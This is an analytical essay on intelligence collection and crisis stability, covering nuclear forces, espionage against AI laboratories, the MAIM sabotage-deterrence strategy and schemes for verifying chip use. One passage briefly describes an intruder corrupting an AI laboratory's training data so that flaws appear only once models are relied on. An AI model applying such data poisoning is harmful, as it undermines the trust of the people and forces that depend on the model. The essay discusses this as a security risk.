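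Collecting more intelligence on a rival can make a crisis more dangerous, although governments have long assumed that it makes one safer. The U-2 flights over Cuba in 1962 support that assumption, but Soviet forces shot down one of the aircraft, and Kennedy's military advisers pressed him to strike back. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), a two-year study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption for crises between nuclear-armed states. In one of its chapters, *Pathways to Escalation*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe two ways collection can provoke a rival. The rival may mistake it for the start of an attack, or may fear that it will show the collector a good opportunity to strike first. Collection may also tempt the collector to take that opportunity. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI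 paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, warns that a clearer picture of a rival can encourage "adventurism" by making leaders more confident of victory.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could help a state find the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that second-strike capability mostly depends on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes drones that keep constant watch on missile trucks and algorithms that combine data from many sensors almost in real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. Satellite radar, which works through cloud, can now detect moving vehicles and measure their speed and direction.

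Pruet and colleagues imagine, as an illustration rather than a prediction, that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. Better superconductors are one possible route, since they could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but as of February 2026 the researchers knew of no breakthrough.

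Tracking can start a chain of reactions even if nobody plans to attack. Suppose state A begins following state B's missile trucks to get early warning of a launch. B notices, but cannot tell whether A wants early warning or is looking for targets. B moves the trucks out of their bases, or lets commanders in the field decide when to fire. A's sensors detect the movement, which looks like preparation for a launch, and A raises its alert level. Hersman and colleagues give the example of North Korea. If it suspected that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft as a threat to those missiles, whatever the aircraft's mission.

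Suppose, using invented numbers, that B expects to lose 100 in a nuclear war that it starts and nothing if there is no war. If its forces are secure, B would lose only slightly more if struck first, say 105, so it would strike first only if it were at least 95% sure that A was about to attack. If A can find most of B's missiles, B might lose 160 if struck first, and the threshold falls to about 63%. Moving the trucks is much less drastic than firing, so B would move them on far weaker suspicions.

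A can make the danger worse by forgetting that its own tracking has frightened B. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is preparing to strike, and knows that B would move its trucks 90% of the time if it were. If A assumes that a peaceful B would move them only 10% of the time, seeing them move raises its estimate to 32%. But a peaceful B that knows A is tracking it might move them half the time, in which case the estimate should be about 9%.

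Hersman and colleagues think the effect of better collection depends on the balance of forces. Great powers that can both retaliate may become safer by seeing each other clearly. Where one arsenal is much smaller, knowledge of its location gives both sides a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

### Why a disarming strike would probably still fail

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is doubtful about a disarming strike mainly because it would be so complex. The attacker would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with missile trucks, bombers that might already be in the air and hidden stores of weapons. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal.

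The table gives the chance of destroying every target, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 50 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real failures would often share a cause, such as a corrupted data feed. That would raise the chance of complete success above these figures but would also make any failure much larger. Fearon's stronger point is that the attacker could not know which row of the table applied to it. He draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so many signals may be impossible for any computer because the necessary information is missing. Decoys would make the problem even harder.

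Horowitz adds that finding a missile truck is only the first step in destroying it. The location has to be sent to a weapon, and the weapon has to reach the truck, which might drive 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. At sea, underwater drones would struggle to follow a submarine and report its position, because they have little power and signals travel badly through water.

A cyberattack on the defender's command system would disable it only temporarily, and Fearon expects that the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also put its weapons in new places. One of Fearon's correspondents suggested keeping missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy navy could not reach them. More alarmingly, a state might hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. Fearon accepts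 that such countermeasures could themselves be dangerous.

He thinks a planned strike is unlikely and the greater risk is an intense crisis in which two governments each fear the other will strike first. His argument is less reassuring in such a crisis. A 60% chance of disarming a rival is a terrible gamble in peacetime, but a leader who already believes nuclear war is certain would compare that gamble with being struck first. The argument is also weaker for small arsenals, judging by the first column of the table.

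### Fear and automation

A state that fears for its second-strike forces may also use AI more dangerously. Horowitz argues that a government confident in its ability to retaliate has little reason to risk automating its warning or launch systems. A less confident one may accept a higher risk of error to gain speed, or to field weapons that can stay hidden for months without a crew. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States.

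The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which most accounts describe as a way to pass launch authority to local commanders if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, as Rehman notes in his Modern War Institute article.

A state that successfully tracks a rival's missiles could increase its own risk of an accidental attack. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. A rival that feared losing its missiles within minutes might remove the person in Petrov's position, or give him too little time to question the warning.

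Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how states will use AI in their nuclear forces. Russia does not fit his argument neatly. It has one of the world's largest and best-protected arsenals, yet it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and Fearon points to Russia's concern about American missile defences. A government's confidence may therefore depend on more than whether its forces can survive. Horowitz also thinks that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers, a motive that would be unrelated to a rival's satellites.

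### An intruder who could be a spy or a saboteur

Breaking into a computer network to spy can also be mistaken for preparing an attack. Suppose state A enters B's network to read messages and leaves itself a way back in, and B discovers the intrusion during a crisis. A could use the same access to install software that deletes orders or shuts down machines. Even if B finds no such software, it cannot be sure that it hasn't missed some or that A won't add it later. B might disconnect the network, which would leave A unable to see what B was doing, or retaliate before A could cause damage.

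Hersman and colleagues think such a discovery might have limited consequences in peacetime, when governments expect to be spied on. But A cannot choose when B will find the intrusion. A may begin an operation for routine reasons, only for B to discover it two years later at the height of a crisis, when B has most reason to read it as preparation for war.

The danger is greatest where networks and satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which Hersman and colleagues call "entanglement". Until the mid-1980s American early-warning satellites watched only for nuclear missiles, but their successors also support conventional operations and missile defence. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider acting against these satellites in a conventional war so that its conventional missiles could get through. American leaders might take this as an attempt to blind them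 before a nuclear attack. Losing its collection tools can therefore alarm a state as much as an intrusion.

An AI laboratory's network presents the same problem. An intruder who can copy a model's training data may also be able to corrupt the data, and the damage might appear only after the armed forces had begun to rely on the model. The laboratory would then have to doubt every model it had trained since the break-in.

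### Spying as theft

A spy who copies an AI model to find out how good it is also acquires the model, whereas a photograph of a missile silo does not help a spy build a missile. AI Frontiers describes "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing secrets to win the race. It is much harder for the victim than for the spy to tell which of the two is happening.

How much a state gains from spying depends on what it takes. Test scores, electricity use and training schedules reveal a rival's progress but do little to help the spying state catch up. Training code helps a great deal, and a state with enough chips can use a model's weights almost immediately. The victim may know only that someone entered its network, and will probably assume the worst. It could tighten security, which would make it harder for the spying state to check for a secret programme. It could also speed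 up to restore its lead, or steal something in return.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, theft makes a race more dangerous because a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay ahead. If both sides know each other's capabilities and the enmity between them is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. A theft that halves the lead lowers the safety level to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

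However, a state that can copy its rival's work has less reason to bomb it. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow and copy an American AGI, which assumes that copying would be possible. Theft may therefore make the trailing state less likely to attack, though it may also make the leading state more anxious.

AI Frontiers notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, and doubts whether the United States and China would do the same over superintelligence. So far the United States has responded fairly calmly, prosecuting the theft of AI secrets and issuing public warnings about the copying of its models. But these thefts happened when few leaders believed the stolen technology would decide who dominated the world.

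### Testing officials' caution

The CSIS and Berkeley study covered 28 technologies, from satellites to modified plants that could detect chemicals. *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, defines eight features that could make such technologies dangerous in a crisis.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | Enters the rival's territory, airspace or networks | A drone over a missile base |
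| Clandestine | Depends on secrecy and causes trouble if exposed | Sensors planted in enemy territory |
| Vulnerable | Is easy for the rival to disable | A slow, visible drone |
| Destructive | Can damage the system it observes | Spyware that can alter messages |
| Dual-use | Serves nuclear and conventional missions | An early-warning satellite |
| Predictive | Helps the collector foresee the rival's actions | AI that spots unusual patterns |
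| Preemptive | Lets the collector act before the rival has finished | Sensors that see missiles leaving base |
| Action-enabling | Creates new military options | A drone that supplies live targeting data |

A drone over enemy territory can combine these features. It is intrusive, so the rival may treat it as an act of war or as scouting for one. If it survives, its pictures may tempt the collector to strike. If the rival shoots it down, the collector must either accept the loss or escalate, a choice the United States faced after losing its Global Hawk.

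The Project on Nuclear Issues' *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* reports the results of eight exercises that researchers ran between February and October 2019 with nearly 150 people, including officials, scholars and military operators. Five exercises concerned the early stages of a crisis over Taiwan, and three concerned a more advanced crisis in which North Korea had seized South Korean territory. In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to collect intelligence, and a policy team playing senior American officials voted on the proposals.

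| Proposed collection | Approvals, China | Approvals, North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| AI analysis | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Intrusion through an unknown software flaw | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Small sensors planted on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The policy teams were much more cautious than the technology teams had expected. They refused to let aircraft or ships enter the rival's recognised territory, even against North Korea, where fighting had already begun and the United States was far stronger. Some technology players thought this was irrational. The policy players replied, in effect, that the information was not worth the risk of provoking a nuclear-armed state.

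They worried more about aircraft than about underwater drones, because a public shootdown could force the president to respond, while the government could quietly ignore the loss of a drone at sea. In the China scenario, they approved fixed nets of underwater drones at narrow passages all four times, but approved roaming drones with better sensors only a third of the time. They had little confidence in stealth, and sometimes preferred a visible aircraft because it would show resolve and not surprise anyone.

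The rival could not have seen some of their precautions. One was a requirement that cyber operations be purely passive. American operators would have to comply, but a Chinese official who found an intrusion could not confirm that it was passive.

The exercises are good evidence that experienced Americans see the danger of provocation, but weaker evidence of what would provoke China or North Korea, because everyone played the American side. The researchers designed them to prompt discussion and did not intend the votes as statistics. Recent news also affected the players. A group that met after the Global Hawk incident spent a long time discussing the risk that China would find drones too tempting a target.

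Hersman, Younis and colleagues warn in *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow* that officials who reject collection during a crisis also take a risk, because they may leave gaps in intelligence that lead to surprise or miscalculation. They recommend that governments use new collection methods in peacetime first, so that their own officials are familiar with them. Peacetime use might also accustom the rival to these methods, although a rival used to constant surveillance might feel no safer.

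### Decoys and fabricated evidence

AI can help a state hide as well as search. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Rehman imagines swarms of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, each adjusting its signature as conditions change. An attacker could insert false images into a satellite feed or fake the voice and face of someone in the nuclear chain of command. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that look like real weapons to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

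Deception lowers the value of good collection. In the earlier example of a government with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, a warning raised the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to 83%. If a deceiver pushed the false-alarm rate up to 10%, the same warning would raise it only to 50%. The government would trust its sources less if it knew the rate had risen, but otherwise it would still act as though it were 83% sure.

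A state may want rivals to overestimate how many nuclear-armed submarines it has at sea. But according to AI Frontiers, it would probably understate its progress towards superintelligence to avoid sabotage. If a rival discovered one such lie, it might stop believing honest reassurance too. For example, a government that had already received a fake video of idle servers would have little reason to trust a genuine one.

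### AI as an intelligence analyst

In the CSIS exercises, the policy teams approved AI analysis in eight of nine votes, probably because it did not require anyone to cross a border. But they asked for it to be tested before a crisis and for its operators to have established high confidence in it. High confidence is also a risk, because people who trust a machine too much tend to stop checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

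In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, participants who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced trust in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to deadly attacks on friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence, and many senior officials may fit that description.

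Distrust can also be dangerous. A good AI system might recognise a false alarm within seconds and give a president more time to think. Officials would lose that time if they ignored the system because an earlier version had failed.

It is still unclear whether AI improves strategic warning. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed existing systems and interviewed officials, academics and people in industry. In April 2025 they found no system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises. Models could score a country's general risk of instability years ahead, forecast the outcome of an expected event such as an election months ahead, and predict where events would occur days or weeks ahead, but they could not reliably predict when a leader would order an attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues attributed this to the small number of past cases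 and the difficulty of modelling individual decisions.

A company called Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry reportedly predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

These findings are compatible because forecasting tests average results over many questions, mostly about public events, so a system could do very well on them and still miss a critical surprise attack. AI models have improved greatly since April 2025, so the review is a poor guide to what they can now do with good evidence. But even a better model has no past AGI races to learn from. It may be more useful for tracking signs of rising risk and working out what could follow a sudden shock, the two tasks that Balakrishnan and colleagues considered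 most promising.

Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI could infer secrets from unprotected information, perhaps even reconstructing roughly what ministers said in private. This would be less provocative than an intrusion because nobody would have to enter a network or recruit an agent. But analysts would have no stolen document to examine, and a leader might mistake a persuasive reconstruction for a record of what was actually said.

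### Whether doubt can restrain an attacker

A state with incomplete intelligence might hold back from a strike that it would be tempted to make if it knew more. In October 1962, for example, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade, partly because he was unsure about the remaining missiles and any that the U-2s had not found.

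Fearon thinks AI could spread this kind of doubt. If each side suspects the other has penetrated its networks, neither can be sure a complicated operation will work, which could be "a mild force for peace". Rehman similarly suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance may reduce the temptation to strike first, but that it may also encourage states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

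A government that doubts its own attack would succeed has a reason to wait, but one that doubts it could retaliate after being attacked has a reason to act early or to let local commanders launch. The same hidden intrusion could cause both doubts. Fearon also says that doubt restrains states best when both sides are equally unsure. A state that believed its AI had found every intruder in its own networks and could disable its rival's networks would lose much of its reason for caution, even if it were wrong.

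An attacker's doubt that it can destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons probably helps to prevent a disarming strike, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Similar doubt would do less to protect an AI programme, because an attacker that destroyed only 80% of a rival's data centres could still delay the programme by months and might consider that a success.

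## Strategies that depend on what rivals can observe

A government that could set a rival's AI programme back by months might threaten to do so to deter the rival from trying for dominance. MAIM, the best-known strategy for competition over superintelligence, relies on this threat and works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Other strategies require less exact knowledge or try to obtain it through agreements. The strategies differ mainly in what a state has to know about its rival, how soon it has to know it, and how much harm a mistake would do.

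### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a state that built superintelligence alone would endanger everyone else. If it kept control of the system, it could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. If it lost control, its rivals would still be in danger. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and they probably can, because the leading projects depend on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly protected networks. A state that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one.

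The sabotage could escalate from covert interference with training runs to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

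*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) singles out "intelligence recursion" as the activity worth deterring. The term means AI research done entirely by AI systems, whereas today AI assists human researchers. To deter it, a rival would have to know how much of a laboratory's research people still do. That is hard to judge from outside, because a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without altering its buildings or electricity use.

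The rival would also have to find out in time. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. The chance of detecting a recursion in time depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service has a 20% chance each month of detecting a recursion, and that sabotage takes a month to prepare. If the recursion lasts a year, the service has a 91% chance of detecting it early enough for sabotage. If it lasts three months, the chance is 36%.

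Watching for longer also produces more false alarms. An intelligence service with a 2% chance of a false alarm each month has a 22% chance of at least one in a year and a 52% chance in three years. MAIM is supposed to hold "for some years", in Hendrycks and Khoja's words, until states can move to something more verifiable. Over such a period, a government with fairly good intelligence would probably have to decide at least once not to act on a warning.

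### Four objections about observation

Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case against MAIM on these grounds in the AI Frontiers article on its observability problem. (Hendrycks is the publication's editor-in-chief, and it also published his reply.)

Arnold's first objection is that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. The limits of measurement described earlier support this. In Arnold's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it, when China is only building a national cloud-computing service. A country watching chips could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new model design.

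The second objection is that if a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to get a clear picture of it, the rival might attack because it was afraid to wait for better evidence. Each government might also expect the other to attack out of this fear, and decide to attack first. Schelling described the same problem in his work on surprise attack, where the concern was missiles rather than laboratories.

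Arnold also expects development to be too scattered to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories, and more in Europe, are developing advanced models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development is less centralised, but the tools do not exist yet and may come too late. For now, this objection looks weaker than the first two, because even a company with offices in many cities needs very large sites to train a leading model, and satellites can find those. It will become stronger if laboratories learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

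The last objection is that spying can cause escalation, because the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft or preparation for sabotage. MAIM makes this ambiguity worse, because a state that finds an intruder in its laboratories has strong reason to assume an attack is coming if its rivals have declared a policy of sabotage.

### The RAND critique and the reply

About a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat lacked credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also found it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They feared the result could be "a hair-trigger balance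 of AI terror".

The number of targets an attacker would have to hit depends on its aim. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei's campus at Horinger holds only about a tenth of the company's main AI chips. Destroying most of China's computing power would therefore mean attacking many sites. Interrupting a single large training run might require attacking only one or two, but the attacker would have to know which ones.

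Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, and so may as well try. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this reasoning holds only if detection is doubtful and the prize is large. Sabotage might also destroy more than the dangerous project. A state that gave up only its autonomous research could keep its commercial data centres, but it might lose them in an attack.

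Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, since poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur acts before the rival succeeds and the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

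Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would be tempted to attack rivals' AI projects even without a formal policy, but such a policy changes how strong the temptation is. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation, which leaves those projects easier to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, easier attacks deter some programmes but also raise the share of attacks that hit a state without one. This trade-off is acceptable only if states have good intelligence on their rivals.

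The comparison with Iran also shows that an attack can leave outsiders knowing less about a programme. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors were measuring Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Afterwards Iran restricted their access, and the inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of it was. A state that sabotaged an AI laboratory could likewise expect to lose its agents and network access there, which would make it harder to tell whether the programme had recovered.

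Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could clarify their limits through continuing talks and use mild sabotage as a warning if the talks failed. If a rival responded by fortifying its laboratories and refusing to negotiate, that would be evidence of hostile intentions.

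Vagueness works better with events that both sides can recognise. Everyone would notice if a power grid went down, but governments could disagree for months about whether a laboratory's research had become autonomous. Even with an unusual amount of published evidence, outsiders could only infer whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The purpose of mild sabotage might not be clear either, because its victim could take it for an accident, a criminal hack or the first stage of a larger attack. A state might also fortify its laboratories simply because it feared sabotage.

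### Whether China would act on what it saw

MAIM also requires governments to act on their intelligence. Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, examined this by assuming that the United States was in the lead and asking what China would do. He split the argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
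- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they separate the chance of seeing the danger from the chance of acting on it.

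Delaney expects China to follow American technical work closely, because American laboratories are unlikely to keep its spies out. He is less sure that China will recognise the danger. A larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might see every detail of an American project and still dismiss it. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than stealing its plans. If the chance that China recognises the danger were 40% rather than 70%, the overall figure would fall to about 14%.

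Even if China recognised the danger, it could still hold back. Its leaders might fear American retaliation, or believe they could stay close behind by copying or stealing American models. The United States might also add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a war. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

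MAIM has some odd policy implications. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor a project and disrupt it without bombing it. The same weakness would let rivals, criminals or terrorists copy the model. An American company would probably struggle to justify weaker security to its shareholders on the grounds of strategic stability.

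### Deciding in advance what evidence would be enough

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough took China to the verge of AGI, or past it, first. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, possibly before China had finished building AGI. Stokes also wants the United States to be ready to steal or reverse-engineer a Chinese AGI.

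His proposal that agencies work out beforehand what intelligence would justify such measures has several advantages. Officials would have to start from how the technology works, as earlier officials did with nuclear weapons, and would discover which facts they could not collect. Leaders would also find it harder to quietly lower the standard in a crisis if they had already agreed on it in calmer conditions.

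Such a standard would probably be difficult to meet. Suppose leaders decide they must be 90% sure that China is a year from AGI, and they start out 10% sure. They would need evidence that is 81 times as likely to appear if the breakthrough is real as if it is not. In the earlier invented example, a warning from good collection was only 45 times as likely. A warning from poor collection was three times as likely, so leaders would need four independent warnings of that kind.

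Governments most easily go wrong in judging whether their sources are independent. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim appeared in many reports but rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, who had made it up.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objects to the whole idea of striking Chinese data centres. He warns that strikes could start a war between nuclear powers, and calls it "the height of recklessness" to attack the centres over how China might use them. Judging future use is a problem for any standard of evidence, because a government can gather facts about what a data centre does now, but its later use may depend on decisions that nobody has made.

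CNAS itself also accepts that the phases into which it divides the competition, such as one in which a state is about to achieve AGI and one in which only that state has it, may blur together. Officials might then spend months arguing over which phase they were in. Preparing the plan could also be dangerous if China learned of it, just as news of an American first-strike plan alarmed Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis.

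The exercise would still be worth holding, mainly because it might show that no realistic evidence could meet the standard. If officials learned that before a crisis, they would have reason to put more effort into strategies that don't depend on meeting that standard.

### Strategies that leave more room for error

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike early.

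His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI in China and elsewhere. It would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and its society harder to damage through better cybersecurity, spare capacity, and practice in running essential services after an attack.

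This strategy still requires a great deal of intelligence. Mazarr expects knowledge of AI progress to become more important than reports on rival armed forces. But unlike MAIM, he wants to use that knowledge to reassure leaders that they are not about to lose, to trace attacks, and to see which abilities are advancing fastest. Mistakes are easier to correct when intelligence is used this way. If Washington wrongly decided that China was ahead in AI for biology, it might waste money on research or vaccines, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead it to sabotage a Chinese laboratory.

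Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that its benefits will take years to appear. If he is right, no single missed warning would be decisive. The sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results during 2026 is some evidence against a slow arrival, but it is weak evidence of how quickly new abilities turn into military power. Mazarr accepts that leaders might become more aggressive if there were a single profound threshold, or if they merely believed there was one.

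Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, alongside stronger defences and redundancy, but hiding them would undercut the reassurance he wants to offer China. China might also copy the practice, leaving American analysts with less to observe.

Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

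A government following this strategy would mainly need to know what weapons its rival was developing, and only secondarily how close the rival was to AGI. Weapons development should be easier to observe. Fearon points out that new designs must still go through engineering, production and training, which suggests there would be factories, tests and exercises to watch. A government that missed the laboratory breakthrough might still detect the weapon before it was deployed. Attacks that are nearly all software are the exception, because a rival could prepare one without building anything visible, and the government might have no clear evidence of it until it happened.

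Neither strategy deals well with a government convinced that its rival will soon be unstoppable. Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed and a sudden defeat less likely, but it offers little to leaders who believe that superintelligence could defeat any defence.

### Why inspections are difficult

Rivals could also agree to tell each other more. But political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think conventional arms control would be hard to apply to AI because inspections would expose too many other secrets.

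*Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that the difficulty of inspecting a technology depends on how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors can identify an intercontinental missile without learning much about anything else. AI is difficult on both counts. The same chips can serve a bank or an army, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might also see customers' data, trade secrets and intelligence work. More access would make cheating easier to catch, but it would also give a rival more to steal or attack.

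Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel in which the leading states would jointly control the supply of the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear equipment, is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to found it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, while continuing to compete with each other. They had to watch what the group's members sold abroad but did not need to enter each other's weapons laboratories.

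A cartel for AI could likewise focus on chip sales and model releases, which outsiders can observe fairly well. But Chinese companies give away some of their best models, and the United States is trying to keep advanced chips from China, which would have to be its main partner in the cartel. A cartel could slow the spread of dangerous AI, but it would do little to reassure its members, because they would learn little about one another's secret projects.

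### Verifying how states use their chips

Engineers have tried to reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy by designing checks that reveal only whether a state is following a rule. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one such system for large training runs.

1. AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a full account of each training run.
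3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that their records match the account.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up an undeclared stock.

Random sampling is powerful because the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips there are. If a state secretly uses a share f of its declared chips, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching it is about

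1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 97% chance of catching a rival takes 34 checks if it misuses 10% of its chips, and 349 if it misuses 1%. In an earlier example, 97% was the detection rate needed to deter a rival that valued success very highly and could easily hide its programme. Ordinary spying would seldom reach that rate, but inspectors might, at least for chips they knew about. They would not find a hidden data centre full of smuggled chips by sampling known ones, which is why the fourth step matters so much.

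Hendrycks and Khoja favour similar measures, including AI-assisted inspections and checks on where chips are. A chip's reply to a coded signal from a computer at a known location can show roughly where the chip is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer, but the reply does not show what the chip is doing.

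Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, which states could eventually combine. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six, but engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology.

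Each government would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. Beijing would be at least as suspicious of a monitoring device designed by an American company. The two countries could design the devices together, or let each side take apart a random selection, but either approach would take time.

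### Showing restraint

A state can also try to reassure its rival by visibly holding back. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI-based capabilities, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them.

A promise to hold back as long as rivals do the same can work when each side can check that the others are complying, as the history of nuclear testing shows. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each country could check for with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the governments could not agree on inspections. An earlier informal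 pause had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret.

AI offers fewer kinds of restraint that a rival could check. China could see that the United States had not built a planned data centre or used a new cyberweapon, but not that an American laboratory had decided against training a particular model. Restraint is also informative only if the state could have acted otherwise. China's shortage of chips makes its restraint hard to interpret, and the United States might hold back a weapon only because the weapon was not ready.

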